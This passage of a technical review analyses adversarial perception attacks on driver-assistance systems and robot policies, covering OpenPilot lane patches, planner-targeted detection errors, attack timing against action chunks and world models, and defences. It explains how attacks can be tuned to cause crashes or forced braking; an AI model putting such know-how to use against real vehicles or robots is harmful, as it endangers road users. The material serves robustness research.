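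Such a conflict is plausible because emergency braking and the driver respond to different dangers. Emergency braking depends only on the distance and speed of whatever is ahead. If the car is turning out of its lane, braking slows it but does not straighten its path, so the car must stop before it crosses the line. A driver who steers back can prevent the accident without stopping. If the braking system takes control at that moment, it overrides steering that would have worked, and the car may not stop in time.

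However, the figures do not support attributing the drop in prevention to emergency braking alone. Adding only the command check to the driver lowered prevention from 69.17% to 38.33%, and adding emergency braking to both raised it to about 50%. Separating the two effects would require runs with the driver and emergency braking but no command check, which the study does not include. It therefore shows that adding safeguards can make the outcome worse, but not which safeguard was responsible.

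The driver and the braking system can also conflict when the braking system is wrong. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 32 people drove a simulator in which emergency braking activated without an obstacle. They could have overridden it by pressing the accelerator, but 25 did not manage to, even though 16 of the 32 had received the kind of explanation found in a car's manual. An appearing attack that reaches the emergency brakes might therefore succeed even with an attentive driver. Giving the driver priority would not necessarily solve this, and it would weaken emergency braking in the false-distance case, where emergency braking prevented every accident and the driver prevented fewer than half.

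### Errors that never let up, and a driver made of rules

The injected errors are realistic in size but not necessarily in duration. In a separate study, *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered the image of the car ahead in recorded videos and measured the effect on OpenPilot's distance estimates. The strongest attack caused an average error of 34 m when the car was within 20 m, and between 8 and 9 m at longer range. The injected errors of 38 m, 15 m and 10 m are somewhat larger but follow a similar pattern. However, Chen, Wang and colleagues used digital perturbations rather than printed patches.

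At a closing speed of 20 mph, the gap takes almost seven seconds to shrink from 80 m to 20 m, and the simulation applied a false distance throughout. A printed patch would have to keep fooling the model as its apparent size and angle changed. The researchers chose to inject errors because only some patches mislead the model enough to cause unsafe driving. The 100% accident rate without safeguards is therefore the rate for an attack that misleads the model that badly throughout the approach. How often a real patch would do so remains untested, as does the effect of an intermittent error, which could repeatedly start and stop the emergency braking.

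The simulated driver corrects the steering perfectly after a 2.5-second delay, which may overstate how well people steer in an emergency. In the study with 32 people, the assistance system also reached its limit in a bend and stopped steering adequately. The participants took only 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to react with the steering wheel, but none of them stayed in their lane. The results are not directly comparable, because the situation differed from a 3% error in curvature.

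Real reaction times also vary widely. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) cites an analysis of 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, whose average take-over times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Drivers tend to take longer when they are doing another task, especially a mentally demanding one. Warnings may leave them less time than they need. In the real-vehicle tests of *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars issued a take-over request only about half a second before they left the lane.

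An attack may trigger no warning, because the system that should give it relies on the same false perception of the road. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) calls this a silent failure and cites earlier experiments in which drivers braked later than in manual driving, or reacted more slowly because they were busy with something else. Chen and colleagues assume a driver who is never busy with anything else and responds to every cue after the same delay.

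## Planning, control and feedback from the vehicle's motion

Even if an attack misleads the perception system long enough for the planner to receive false information, the car may still drive correctly, because the planner may pick the same path anyway and a short error changes a heavy vehicle's motion very little. However, a few small errors at the wrong moment can cause a collision, and the car's own motion can turn a small steady error into a large one.

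### Errors that leave the plan unchanged

Many planners generate candidate trajectories, give each a penalty for risk, discomfort and delay, and pick the one with the lowest penalty. An error matters only if it changes which trajectory that is. If staying in the lane has a penalty of 2 and changing lanes has a penalty of 5, a false object at the roadside that raises the penalty for staying to 3 has no effect. An error that shifts each penalty by at most ε cannot change the choice if the best trajectory's penalty is lower than the next by more than 2ε. When two options are almost equal, such as going or waiting at a junction, a tiny error can change the choice.

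Many objects also have little influence on the plan, such as a car driving away in another lane. *AdvDO*, by Cao, Xiao and colleagues, measured this effect for errors in predicted motion. In their attack, another vehicle drives a slightly unusual path chosen to mislead the car's prediction module, and no images are altered. With one prediction network, the attack raised the average error in predicted positions by 85%. The increase was 49% when each error was weighted by how strongly it affected the planner's cost function.

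Planners and controllers also limit how hard the car can accelerate or steer, and some rule out whole kinds of movement. One of the two planners in the same study always keeps to the middle of its lane, so no attack made it leave the road, while the other, which can steer more freely, left the road in 43 of 150 scenes. But the lane-keeping planner could not swerve to avoid oncoming vehicles, and it collided in 26 scenes, compared with 10 for the other.

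Replanning limits the damage further. A planner may plan several seconds ahead, but it usually replaces the plan after a fraction of a second, so the car carries out only the beginning of a bad plan. In the runs above, the car followed a single six-second plan. When it made a new plan every half second, collisions fell from 26 to 12 with the lane-keeping planner. With the other planner, collisions fell from 10 to 7, and the car left the road in 23 scenes instead of 43. Replanning may not explain the whole drop, because in the replanning runs Cao and colleagues used a different version of the attack, designed to mislead six predictions in a row.

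### Small errors that cause a collision

Even if a planner ignores most perception errors, a perception system that is good overall might still cause a crash. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for planner inputs that score well on standard measures of perception quality but lead to a collision.

They tested two planners in five simulated driving scenarios. Instead of altering images, they changed the list of detected vehicles before it reached the tracker, which deleted a track after one second without a detection. Their search had two stages:

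1. Remove one vehicle from the list for the whole run. If this causes a collision, shorten the gap in detection from both ends for as long as the collision still happens.
2. Restore some of the missing detections at random, with small errors in position and orientation. Keep the change if the perception score rises and the car still crashes.

The score in the table combines the nuScenes detection score, a common measure of detector accuracy, with a penalty for long gaps in detection. A perfect detector scores 1.

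| Scenario | Missed detections after stage 1 | Missed detections after stage 2 | Average position error | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 172 of 465 | 63 of 473 | 0.55 m | 0.88 |
| Following a car that overtakes | 69 of 682 | 35 of 709 | 0.05 m | 0.98 |
| Overtaking a parked car | 63 of 341 | 2 of 341 | 0.21 m | 0.97 |
| Turning right | 70 of 817 | 6 of 813 | 0.14 m | 0.98 |
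| Turning left | 48 of 378 | 1 of 384 | 0.12 m | 0.97 |

In the left turn, a single missed detection and position errors averaging 12 cm were enough to cause a collision. Most of the inputs in the table scored higher than the camera-lidar network BEVFusion did on any scene in its validation data. Following another car was harder to disrupt, perhaps because the planner only has to adjust speed.

These inputs score well because the measures average over many vehicles and moments. The search put the errors where the car was close to the vehicle it would hit, and added almost no error to the other vehicles. In some cases it shifted the reported position a little further in each frame, which pulls the track away much as tracker hijacking does.

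Sadeghi and colleagues then checked how precise the errors had to be to cause a collision. They randomly added or removed detections, shifted positions, and reran the planner. As these changes grew, the share of runs that still ended in a collision fell quickly, while the perception score stayed high for longer. Most inputs similar to the dangerous ones are therefore harmless.

This gives some protection against a printed pattern, because the pattern's effect on the detector varies with light, distance and angle. An attacker would have to cause a specific sequence of small errors at the right moment, and the study did not test whether any change to an image could do that.

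But isolated failures are easy to miss in testing. Before the search, Sadeghi and colleagues had tuned the system until it had no collisions in 100 random samples of realistic detector errors per scenario. If 3% of such samples led to a collision, a set of 100 would still include no collisions about 5% of the time. The dangerous inputs were also fairly ordinary according to a statistical model of BEVFusion's mistakes. The researchers could not estimate how often such errors would occur on a road, because that depends on the combined probability of all the dangerous inputs, not on the probability of any single one.

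### How inertia smooths fast errors

If an error does change the plan, the controller and the vehicle still take time to respond. A simple model is a first-order response, in which the output y moves towards the command u at a rate proportional to the remaining gap:

τ dy/dt = u − y.

The time constant τ is the time the output takes to cover 63% of a sudden change in the command. If the command swings back and forth f times a second, the share of the swing that reaches the output is

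1/√(1 + (2πfτ)²).

With τ = 0.5 s, the response almost removes a fast error but passes a slow one nearly in full.

| Frequency of the error | Share that reaches the output |
|---|---|
| 15 Hz | 2% |
| 5 Hz | 6% |
| 1 Hz | 30% |
| 0.1 Hz | 95% |
| Constant | 100% |

With a camera that takes 30 frames a second, the error can alternate at no more than 15 Hz, to the left in one frame and to the right in the next. If an attack instead works in every other frame but always pushes the same way, the error might switch between 0 and 1 m, which is a constant 0.5 m plus an alternation of 0.5 m either way. The response removes nearly all of the alternation but none of the constant part, so the attack keeps half its effect.

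The vehicle's position changes even more slowly, because a sideways acceleration has to build up speed before it moves the car far. An acceleration error a that lasts for time t displaces the car by ½at². An error of 1 m/s² moves it 5 mm in 0.1 s and 3.1 m in 2.5 s, which is 625 times as far in 25 times the time. After the short error ends, the car still drifts sideways at 0.1 m/s and moves another 24 cm over the next 2.4 s if nothing corrects it.

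Steering limits slow the effect further. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) calculated the effect of these limits in OpenPilot, which processed 20 frames a second and could turn the steering wheel at most 0.25° every hundredth of a second. One bad frame can produce a 90° steering command, but the wheel turns at most 1.25° before the next frame arrives. At 45 mph, this shifts the car by no more than 0.3 mm.

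If the attack continues, the displacement grows roughly with the cube of time, because each bad frame adds to the steering angle, which adds to the sideways speed, which adds to the displacement. The table scales up the 0.3 mm figure on the assumption that every bad frame adds the full 1.25° and that the car steers back at the same maximum rate as soon as the attack stops.

| Bad frames in a row | Duration | Displacement when the attack stops | Largest displacement afterwards |
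|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 0.3 mm | 1 mm |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 1.7 cm | 15 cm |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 12 cm | 1.2 m |

After half a second the car is only 12 cm off course, but it has already turned towards the side of the road. The limit that slowed the error also slows the correction. Sato and colleagues calculate that a car in the middle of a typical US highway lane has 0.735 m to spare on each side. In this example, the car would leave the lane even though the attack stopped long before the car reached the line.

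### Attacks that outlast the car's reaction

The time an attack needs therefore depends on how quickly the system has to act and how quickly it can recover. Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026), in *RACF*, tested this with a small laboratory car that had to stop at a stop sign. Once the car had detected the sign reliably, they covered the sign with an adversarial patch during the part of the approach where the car should brake. They counted late braking as a failure, even if the car eventually stopped.

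| Attack duration | Frames without a detection | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 7–8 | 50% |
| 1.0 s | 15–16 | 90% |
| 3.0 s | 48–58 | 100% |

The car braked once it had accumulated enough detections and was close enough to the sign. A short attack could end while the car still had room to stop, but a three-second attack covered the whole period in which the car had to react.

Interruptions in the attack also let the car stop. When the patch covered 30% or 60% of the sign, the detector became less confident but still found the sign now and then, and the car always stopped. The attack worked reliably only when the patch covered at least 90% of the sign. A patch that large hides so much of the sign that plain cardboard might have worked as well. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how long a detector can fail before the car fails to stop than about adversarial patterns.

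Tsai and colleagues then added a correction method that compares the depth camera with a lidar. When their measurements differ, the system replaces part of the camera's distance estimate with a corrected one based partly on a forecast from recent measurements. In tests with attacks of 0.5 to 3 seconds, the car made 5 of 30 stops correctly without the correction and 24 of 30 with it. Without an attack, it made all 30. The remaining failures came mainly from three-second attacks. Tsai and colleagues attribute them to the limited time over which the method can recover. This is plausible because a forecast becomes less reliable the longer it replaces real measurements.

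The samples are small, and the description of the trials is inconsistent. Ten runs per setting with two stops each would make 20 stops instead of 30. The study also does not give the number of trials for each duration in the table. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but an increase with duration would be expected because the car needs to brake in time.

### Errors that shrink, add up or grow

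A car corrects its course many times a second, so an error's later effect depends on how the system responds to the deviation it has already caused. Let x(t) be the car's sideways deviation from its path at step t, and let d(t) be the new disturbance in that step. A simple model is

x(t+1) = a x(t) + d(t),

where a is the factor by which an existing deviation changes from one step to the next. If a = 0.9, the car removes a tenth of its deviation in each step. If a = 1.1, the deviation grows by a tenth.

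A single disturbance of size 1 leaves a deviation of a²⁰ after 20 further steps. If the same disturbance occurs at each of 20 steps, the deviations add up to 1 + a + a² + … + a¹⁹.

| a | Deviation from one disturbance, 20 steps later | Deviation from a constant disturbance, after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 8.8 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 6.7 | 57 |

With a = 0.9, the effect of a single disturbance nearly disappears, but a constant disturbance builds up a deviation that approaches 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times its size. If the disturbance alternates between left and right, the deviation settles at about half the size of one disturbance. The take-over effect in GPS spoofing grows exponentially, which corresponds to a value of a above 1.

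Börner and Steinke (2021), in *Measuring LTI System Resilience against Adversarial Disturbances*, studied three connected pendulums that an attacker pushes out of position and a defender brings back to rest. The system is stable, so it returns to rest by itself given enough time. When time is short, it matters where the defender can act. If both sides could push all three pendulums, the attacker needed about seven times as much control energy as the defender. If the attacker pushed the left pendulum and the defender could reach only the middle one, the defender needed about 25 times as much as the attacker. A car has a similar problem when it has to counter a steering error with its emergency brakes.

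The pendulum defender knows the true state of the system. In an attack on perception, the controller does not. Suppose the car is x metres from the middle of its lane, but the camera adds a constant error e, so the controller measures x + e. If it removes a tenth of the measured deviation in each step, then

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.1(x(t) + e) = 0.9x(t) − 0.1e.

The deviation settles at −e. The controller is stable and works as intended, but it steers the car to the false middle of the lane and keeps it there.

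### A bounded error can still be dangerous

Control theorists call a system input-to-state stable if the effect of its starting deviation fades with time and a limited disturbance can cause only a limited deviation. In symbols,

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(D),

where D is the largest disturbance up to time t. The function β describes what remains of the starting deviation and shrinks to zero as time passes. The function γ gives the most that the disturbances can add. It is zero when there is no disturbance and increases with D. For the model with a = 0.9, the condition becomes

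|x(t)| ≤ 0.9ᵗ |x(0)| + 10D.

This rules out the runaway growth that occurs with a = 1.1, but the car can still leave its lane. If it starts in the middle of a highway lane with 0.735 m to spare, the bound guarantees that it stays in the lane only if D is below about 7 cm per step. Sato and colleagues put the margin on a narrow local road at 0.285 m, which lowers the limit to less than 3 cm. A car that starts near the edge of its lane can tolerate even less.

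The guarantee also holds only while the model describes the car accurately. A real car may correct small deviations but fail to correct large ones, because its tyres lose grip, its steering reaches a limit or its camera no longer captures both lane lines. A bound on the deviation is therefore useful for safety only if it is smaller than the space available and the designer knows how large a disturbance an attacker can cause.

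### A pattern on the road and a car that moves

An attack that changes the steering also changes every later camera image. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, turning the car by 1° shifts the whole scene by about 17 pixels. Moving the car 0.3 m sideways shifts a point 10 m away by 30 pixels, but a point 30 m away by only 10. A perturbation computed in advance for the original path may no longer fit the camera's images. A printed pattern has to keep working from the positions the car reaches after the pattern has changed its steering.

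Sato and colleagues built their attack, the Dirty Road Patch, around this dependence. The patch looks like a dirty road repair and makes OpenPilot detect lane lines that bend to one side. The researchers started from a recording of a normal drive. For each frame, they calculated how OpenPilot would steer in response to the patch and where the car would be by the next frame. They then shifted and rotated the next recorded image to match that position. This let them optimise one fixed pattern for the whole path.

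The attack was tested on 40 recorded clips, once to the left and once to the right in each, with no vehicle close ahead. It counted as successful if the simulated car left its lane within 2.5 s, the time allowed for a driver to react. It succeeded in 97.5% to 100% of cases, depending on how conspicuous the pattern was allowed to be, and took about 0.9 s on average.

They also compared it with a patch optimised for many random positions and angles around a single frame, without calculating how the car would move.

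| Patch length | Success when optimised with the car's motion | Success when optimised around one frame |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% |
| 18 m | 83% | 9% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% |

The large difference supports the view that a printed pattern must suit the path the car takes. However, the more successful patch also had the advantage of being optimised over a sequence of frames. Isolating the effect of the steering would have required a third patch, also optimised over a sequence of frames, but along the original path.

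Sato and colleagues designed the patch to tolerate errors in the car's predicted motion. It still succeeded in 95% of cases when the car was on average 1 m from its predicted position, and at least 88% of the time when the car started close to either edge of the lane. A change in the car's path is therefore weak protection against a large patch designed this way.

### What the patch tests did not connect

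In a closed-loop simulator, the patch caused a collision with a barrier or an oncoming truck in every run, from 18 starting positions in each of two scenarios. In a test with a printed patch on a 1:12 scale model road and a stationary camera, OpenPilot output a steering angle of 24.5° to the left, close to the intended 23.4°.

Finally, they drove a real car at 28 mph past cardboard boxes placed just outside its lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten trials with an attack and in none of the ten without one. Its automatic emergency braking never activated.

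But the researchers never drove a full-size car over a printed patch, because they did not have access to a private test site. In the real-car test, they replaced the lane detector's output with a sequence recorded in the simulator. The car's movement could not change that sequence, so the test shows how the car responds to a persistent false lane, but not whether the changing view would have weakened a printed patch.

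The results also apply to one system, OpenPilot, and the main version tested dates from December 2019. Patches made for one of three early versions fooled the other two 63% of the time on average, so even an update to OpenPilot could make some patches fail.

In *WIP*, Liang, Jiao and colleagues later traced how the error passed through OpenPilot in a simulator. The patch moved the car more than 1 m sideways, far enough to enter the opposite lane. The car returned to its own lane after the patch ended, but it could have hit oncoming traffic before then.

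Liang and colleagues also found that one of OpenPilot's precautions contributed to the error. The planner combined the detected lane lines with a separate prediction of the path ahead, and gave the lane lines less weight when the system was less confident about them. Near the patch, this confidence dropped sharply, so the planner relied more on the predicted path. But the same network produced that path from the same images, and the patch had bent it too, so this backup was no more reliable than the lane lines.

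### Planners that become more cautious

The drop in confidence can also serve as a warning. In one of Liang and colleagues' simulations, confidence began to drop about 10 m before the car reached the patch, while the car was still on course. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) used this drop to switch OpenPilot to a more cautious mode.

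In this mode, the system estimates the uncertainty of each point on the lane lines. It combines the network's own estimate of noise with the variation between 20 runs of the network, each with some connections switched off at random. It then moves each point inwards by that amount. Distant points are less certain, so the space between the lines narrows with distance, and the planner aims for a path inside it. As uncertainty rises, the system gives this path more weight relative to OpenPilot's usual one.

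To limit the damage further, the system keeps its last seven perception results, which cover 0.35 s, and uses the one with the highest confidence. It also brakes, so the vehicle travels less distance with a steering error before the next correction.

In the simulator, the patch moved the original OpenPilot sideways by 0.8 to 1.2 m and the modified version by 0.1 to 0.4 m. The modification reduced the deviation by 55% to 91%, depending on the patch's position and how much of its surface the attacker could alter. In a separate test on recorded highway images, it reduced the deviation by about 67%. The system could not change its speed in that test, so the improvement must have come from planning and steering, not braking.

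Jiao and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack that also keeps the system's confidence high. Such an attack might never trigger the cautious mode, and the car would follow the false lane as before. An attacker could also exploit the cautious mode by using a pattern that only lowers the system's confidence. This would make the car brake, which may be all the attacker wants when another vehicle is close behind.

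## Learned policies without a separate tracker

A learned policy that maps images to actions in one network has no hit count, reserved age or gate, so it has no explicit rule for ignoring a single bad frame. Whether an error fades depends on any memory inside the network, how many actions the machine executes from each network output, and the machine's own motion.

Recent tests cover two main kinds of robot policy. A vision-language-action policy takes camera images and a written instruction and returns movements for a robot, usually an arm. Most of these policies learn by copying human demonstrations, which is called imitation learning. The other kind uses a recurrent world model, which keeps an internal state, a list of numbers that summarises what has happened so far, and learns to predict how that state will change. A second network picks actions from this state and learns from rewards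 instead of demonstrations.

### Why small errors can compound

An imitation learner trains on the situations its demonstrator encountered. A mistake can take the robot into a situation the demonstrations did not cover, where its next action is more likely to be wrong too. For discrete actions, such as choosing words or chess moves, earlier theory shows that the resulting error grows at most polynomially with the number of steps. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error can grow much faster when actions are continuous, such as steering angles or arm movements. In their worst case, it grows in proportion to 1.05ᴴ over H steps until it reaches a fixed limit. At 20 actions a second, that is a factor of about 130 after five seconds.

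This can happen even if the machine is stable both on its own and under the demonstrator's control, in a strict version of the stability condition from the previous section. A simplified example shows how. Let x be the deviation and u the control action, and suppose the learner has one of two machines:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t), or x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) − u(t).

With no action, the deviation x halves at every step on both machines. A demonstrator on the first machine might use u = −0.6x, which reduces the deviation to −0.1x after one step. The same rule on the second machine gives 1.1x, so the deviation grows by a tenth at every step. If the demonstrator is so good that x is always zero, the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which machine it has.

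In this example, the learner could do nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed their problem so that doing nothing fails to copy the demonstrator, and no smooth policy can both copy the demonstrator well and remain stable on every possible machine. When they simulated a case of this kind, sending no commands at first produced larger errors than the learned policies did, but smaller errors in the long run.

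The theorem describes a worst case for a policy's own mistakes, but it matters for adversarial perturbations because a wrong action has the same physical effect whether a patch or an ordinary mistake caused it. It shows that errors may not fade even when the machine is well-behaved, but it does not show how often they grow in real policies. It applies to smooth policies that use only the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations avoid this error growth.

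### Several actions from one image

Most current robot policies predict a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk, from a single observation. The robot carries out all or part of the chunk before the policy uses a new image. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz et al., 2026) reports that nearly every large robot-policy project since 2023 has used chunks.

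When a policy outputs actions in chunks, the effect of a brief perturbation depends heavily on timing. Suppose the camera takes 20 frames a second and the robot carries out 20 actions a second, in chunks of eight. The policy then uses one frame in eight. Perturbing one randomly chosen frame has a 7 in 8 chance of doing nothing and a 1 in 8 chance of hitting a frame the policy uses, which can corrupt eight actions in a row. The average is one corrupted action per perturbed frame, the same as without chunks. An attacker who knows when the policy takes its next image can corrupt eight actions every time.

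A different design might avoid this. On a benchmark of 90 simulated tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found that a policy that bases each action on one slightly older image did at least as well as one that used chunks. Such a policy uses each image for only one action, so a bad frame would corrupt only that action. They did not test it with perturbed images.

Chunks can also prevent errors from compounding, since a policy cannot make a deviation worse by reacting to it in the middle of a chunk. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved that long enough chunks keep errors from growing exponentially if the machine is stable without feedback from the policy. They argue that many robot arms meet this condition because a fast low-level controller holds the arm to the commanded position. For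 less stable machines, they recommend adding noise to the demonstrator's actions during data collection, so that the demonstrations include recoveries.

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested how often errors shrink. At thousands of moments in twelve simulated manipulation tasks, Goyal disturbed a single action by about the size of the policy's typical error and compared the disturbed run with an undisturbed one. In one version of the test, the robot carried out the remaining actions as planned. In the other, which covered the ten tasks with a trained policy, the policy replanned at every step.

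Without replanning, the difference between the two runs shrank by at least half over 24 steps at no more than 5.5% of the moments in any task. It at least doubled at 3% to 31% of them, and at the rest it changed too little or too irregularly to classify. Over the first eight steps, it doubled at 40% to 85% of the moments. Errors therefore tend to grow quickly and then level off. Replanning often stopped the growth but rarely made the error shrink.

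An error that neither grows nor shrinks corresponds to a = 1 in the model from the previous section. If a command should move an arm by 2 cm but moves it by 3 cm, the arm stays 1 cm out of place until something corrects it. This may not matter for picking up a large box, but it does for putting a peg into a hole. Goyal measured deviations rather than failed tasks. Each test also used a single random error, whereas an attack can cause many errors in a harmful direction.

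### A memory that new images correct

Like a Kalman filter, a recurrent world model predicts its next internal state and then corrects the prediction with each new image. However, the model learns during training how strongly an image should change the state, and it has no explicit test for rejecting an image that contradicts the prediction.

In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined how the timing of attacks affects this memory. They used four agents from the Dreamer family, which share the same basic structure but differ in how they learn to represent images. The attacker had full access to each agent and could compute a new digital perturbation for every attacked frame. The five attacks had different targets inside the agent, such as its choice of action, its estimate of how well it was doing, or its internal state. The researchers compared these attacks with random noise.

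On four simulated control tasks, the researchers attacked every frame, only the first or second half of the episode, or every second, fourth or sixth frame. To summarise the results, they calculated the agent's average score R over perturbation sizes ε from 0 to 0.12 and divided it by 1,000, the scale of the task scores:

nAUC = (1/1000) × (1/0.12) × ∫ R(ε) dε.

A higher value means the agent withstood the attack better. The estimate of the integral uses four perturbation sizes, including zero, so an attack that reduced the score to zero at the other three sizes would still leave a sixth of the agent's normal value.

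The table shows the results for two of the agents, with the five attacks averaged.

| Frames attacked | R2-Dreamer, noise | R2-Dreamer, attacks | Dreamer-InfoNCE, noise | Dreamer-InfoNCE, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| First half | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Second half | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Every second frame | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
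| Every fourth frame | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Attacking every second frame still did considerable damage, but attacking every fourth frame had little more effect than noise. Halving the number of attacked frames in this way shrank the gap between noise and attack from 0.18 to 0.02 for R2-Dreamer and from 0.22 to 0.05 for Dreamer-InfoNCE. The other two agents also recovered most of their score at every fourth frame under the one attack that targeted the agreement between the predicted and corrected states.

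The researchers explain that clean images pull the internal state back towards the correct one. In their simplified analysis, errors in the state add up and fade like the car's deviation in the previous section. With a = 0.6, an error of 1 falls to 0.6, 0.36 and 0.22 over three clean frames. If every frame adds an error of 1, the total builds up to 2.5. If only every second frame adds one, the total peaks at about 1.6. With every fourth frame, it peaks at about 1.15, hardly more than the newest error alone.

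This accounts for only part of the result. In the same example, perturbing every fourth frame instead of every second halves the average error over time, from 1.25 to 0.63, but the loss of score fell by much more. The tasks probably also tolerate small errors better than large ones. For example, a controller that balances a pole can correct a slight tilt, but the pole falls if the tilt becomes too large.

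Attacks on the first half of the episode did more harm than attacks on the second half, even though both covered the same number of frames. The researchers take this as evidence that early errors remain in the agent's memory after the attack stops. But the early attack could also have left the agent's body in a worse position. A simulated walker that falls early has to get up before it can score, even if its memory is correct by then. Separating the two explanations would require resetting the agent's memory halfway through without moving its body, which the researchers did not do.

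### After the patch is gone

In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) isolated the physical after-effects of attacking OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action policy that plans eight actions at a time and carries out 20 a second. They added a digital patch covering 5% of the image to both camera views while a simulated arm did household tasks. When the patch stayed for the whole episode, the success rate fell from 91% to 9% on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten longer tasks, and from 94% to 20% on a second set, LIBERO-Goal.

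The researchers then tested whether the robot could still finish the task if the patch disappeared partway through:

1. Run the task with the patch until it has a clear effect, meaning that it changes the planned actions more than a patch of random pixels usually does at two planning points in a row. They call the first of these points the onset.
2. Save the complete state of the simulation at the onset and again one, two and five chunks later.
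3. Restore each saved state, remove the patch, and let the same policy continue with the number of steps it had left.

The simulator's standard save file left out the gripper's last internal command, the current camera image and some details of the scene, which was enough to change the robot's next action after a restore. The researchers added the missing data and checked that a restored run repeated every action of the original. The saved data contain no earlier images, so any lasting effect must come from the position and motion of the robot and the objects.

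They also ran three non-adversarial controls in the same episodes. The first used a patch of random pixels that blocked the same part of the image as the adversarial patch. The other two used no patch but added errors to the robot's actions that were as large on average as those the adversarial patch had caused. One changed the error's direction randomly at each planning point, and the other kept one random direction throughout the episode. The table shows how often the robot completed the LIBERO-Long tasks after each kind of disturbance ended.

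| Disturbance ends | Adversarial patch | Error in a fixed direction | Error in changing directions | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At onset | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| 1 chunk later | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 chunks later | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| 5 chunks later | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% |

Five chunks take only two seconds. The comparison includes only episodes that the robot completed when undisturbed (77 at onset and 69 at five chunks), so difficult tasks or too little remaining time do not alone explain the lower rates. The gap between the adversarial patch and the fixed-direction error is about 51 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 38 to 62).

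On LIBERO-Goal, recovery fell from 96.8% at onset to 93.5% one chunk later and 39.3% five chunks after onset, compared with 85% to 93% for the controls. The patch usually took effect within the first half second, before the arm had reached any objects, whereas on LIBERO-Long it typically took almost three seconds. The same wrong movement does less harm while the arm is far from anything it could knock or miss. Similarly, missing a stop sign matters less when the car is far from the point where it must brake.

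### Why these errors were harder to undo

Wu and colleagues did not identify the mechanism. No object left the workspace, and every failed run ended because the robot ran out of steps. Some of those runs might have succeeded with more steps. On LIBERO-Long, the arm spent more time touching its surroundings under the adversarial patch than in the other runs.

Consistent direction cannot fully explain the harm done by the adversarial patch. Its errors pointed in similar directions from one planning point to the next, but the fixed-direction errors were even more consistent and did much less harm. The patch's errors may have opposed the movements the task needed. If the arm has to move 2 cm forward, a 2 cm backward error cancels that progress, while a 2 cm sideways error does not. An error in a random direction rarely opposes the needed movement for long, because that movement changes direction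 during the task, but a patch could oppose it at every stage. This would fit the robots running out of steps, but the study did not test it.

Part of the gap may also come from the researchers matching errors by their average absolute size over all the numbers that make up an action. If an action has seven numbers, an error concentrated in one of them is about 2.6 times as long, measured as a straight-line distance, as an error spread evenly over all seven with the same average. The simulator also clipped any action that exceeded its limits, which may have made some of the added errors smaller than intended. Neither problem affects the comparison with the random patch, where the gap was largest.

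The researchers repeated that comparison on the original OpenVLA, which plans one action at a time. Five chunks' worth of time after onset, it recovered in about 3% of 33 episodes after the adversarial patch and in 42% after the random one. The lasting effect therefore does not depend on action chunks. But this policy completed only 54% of tasks without any patch. It also shares most of its network with OpenVLA-OFT, so the two tests are not independent.

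All the results come from simulation and from one method of making patches. The patch was digital and stayed in the same place in the image, which a printed patch would not. The study is strong evidence that two seconds of wrong actions can leave a robot unable to recover in time, but weaker evidence about how often a real patch would cause this.

### The cost of a late response

If recovery becomes less likely with every chunk, a defence has to act quickly. Wu and colleagues tested this with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they trained to make the policy act as if the patch were absent. They switched the adapter on at fixed times instead of relying on a detector, and they left the patch in the image.

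| Defence | LIBERO-Long, 1 chunk after onset | LIBERO-Long, 5 chunks | LIBERO-Goal, 1 chunk | LIBERO-Goal, 5 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Ordinary training with adversarial patches | 48.7% | 21.8% | 85.7% | 45.2% |
| Adapter | 47.4% | 20.5% | 88.1% | 39.3% |

A delay of 1.6 seconds more than halved the adapter's success on both LIBERO-Long and LIBERO-Goal tasks. Ordinary training on demonstration images with added patches worked about as well as the adapter, so timing mattered much more than the choice between these two defences. The samples are small, with 26 episodes on LIBERO-Long and 28 on LIBERO-Goal for each of three training runs, but the drop was similar in all defences trained with patches.

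The adapter may have failed because the robot was already in a bad position, or because the patch was still there and the adapter did not fully cancel its effect. The drop between one and five chunks mostly reflects the first cause, since the adapter and the patch were the same in both cases. A real defence would also need time to detect the attack, which these figures do not include.

### Attacks that last for the whole drive

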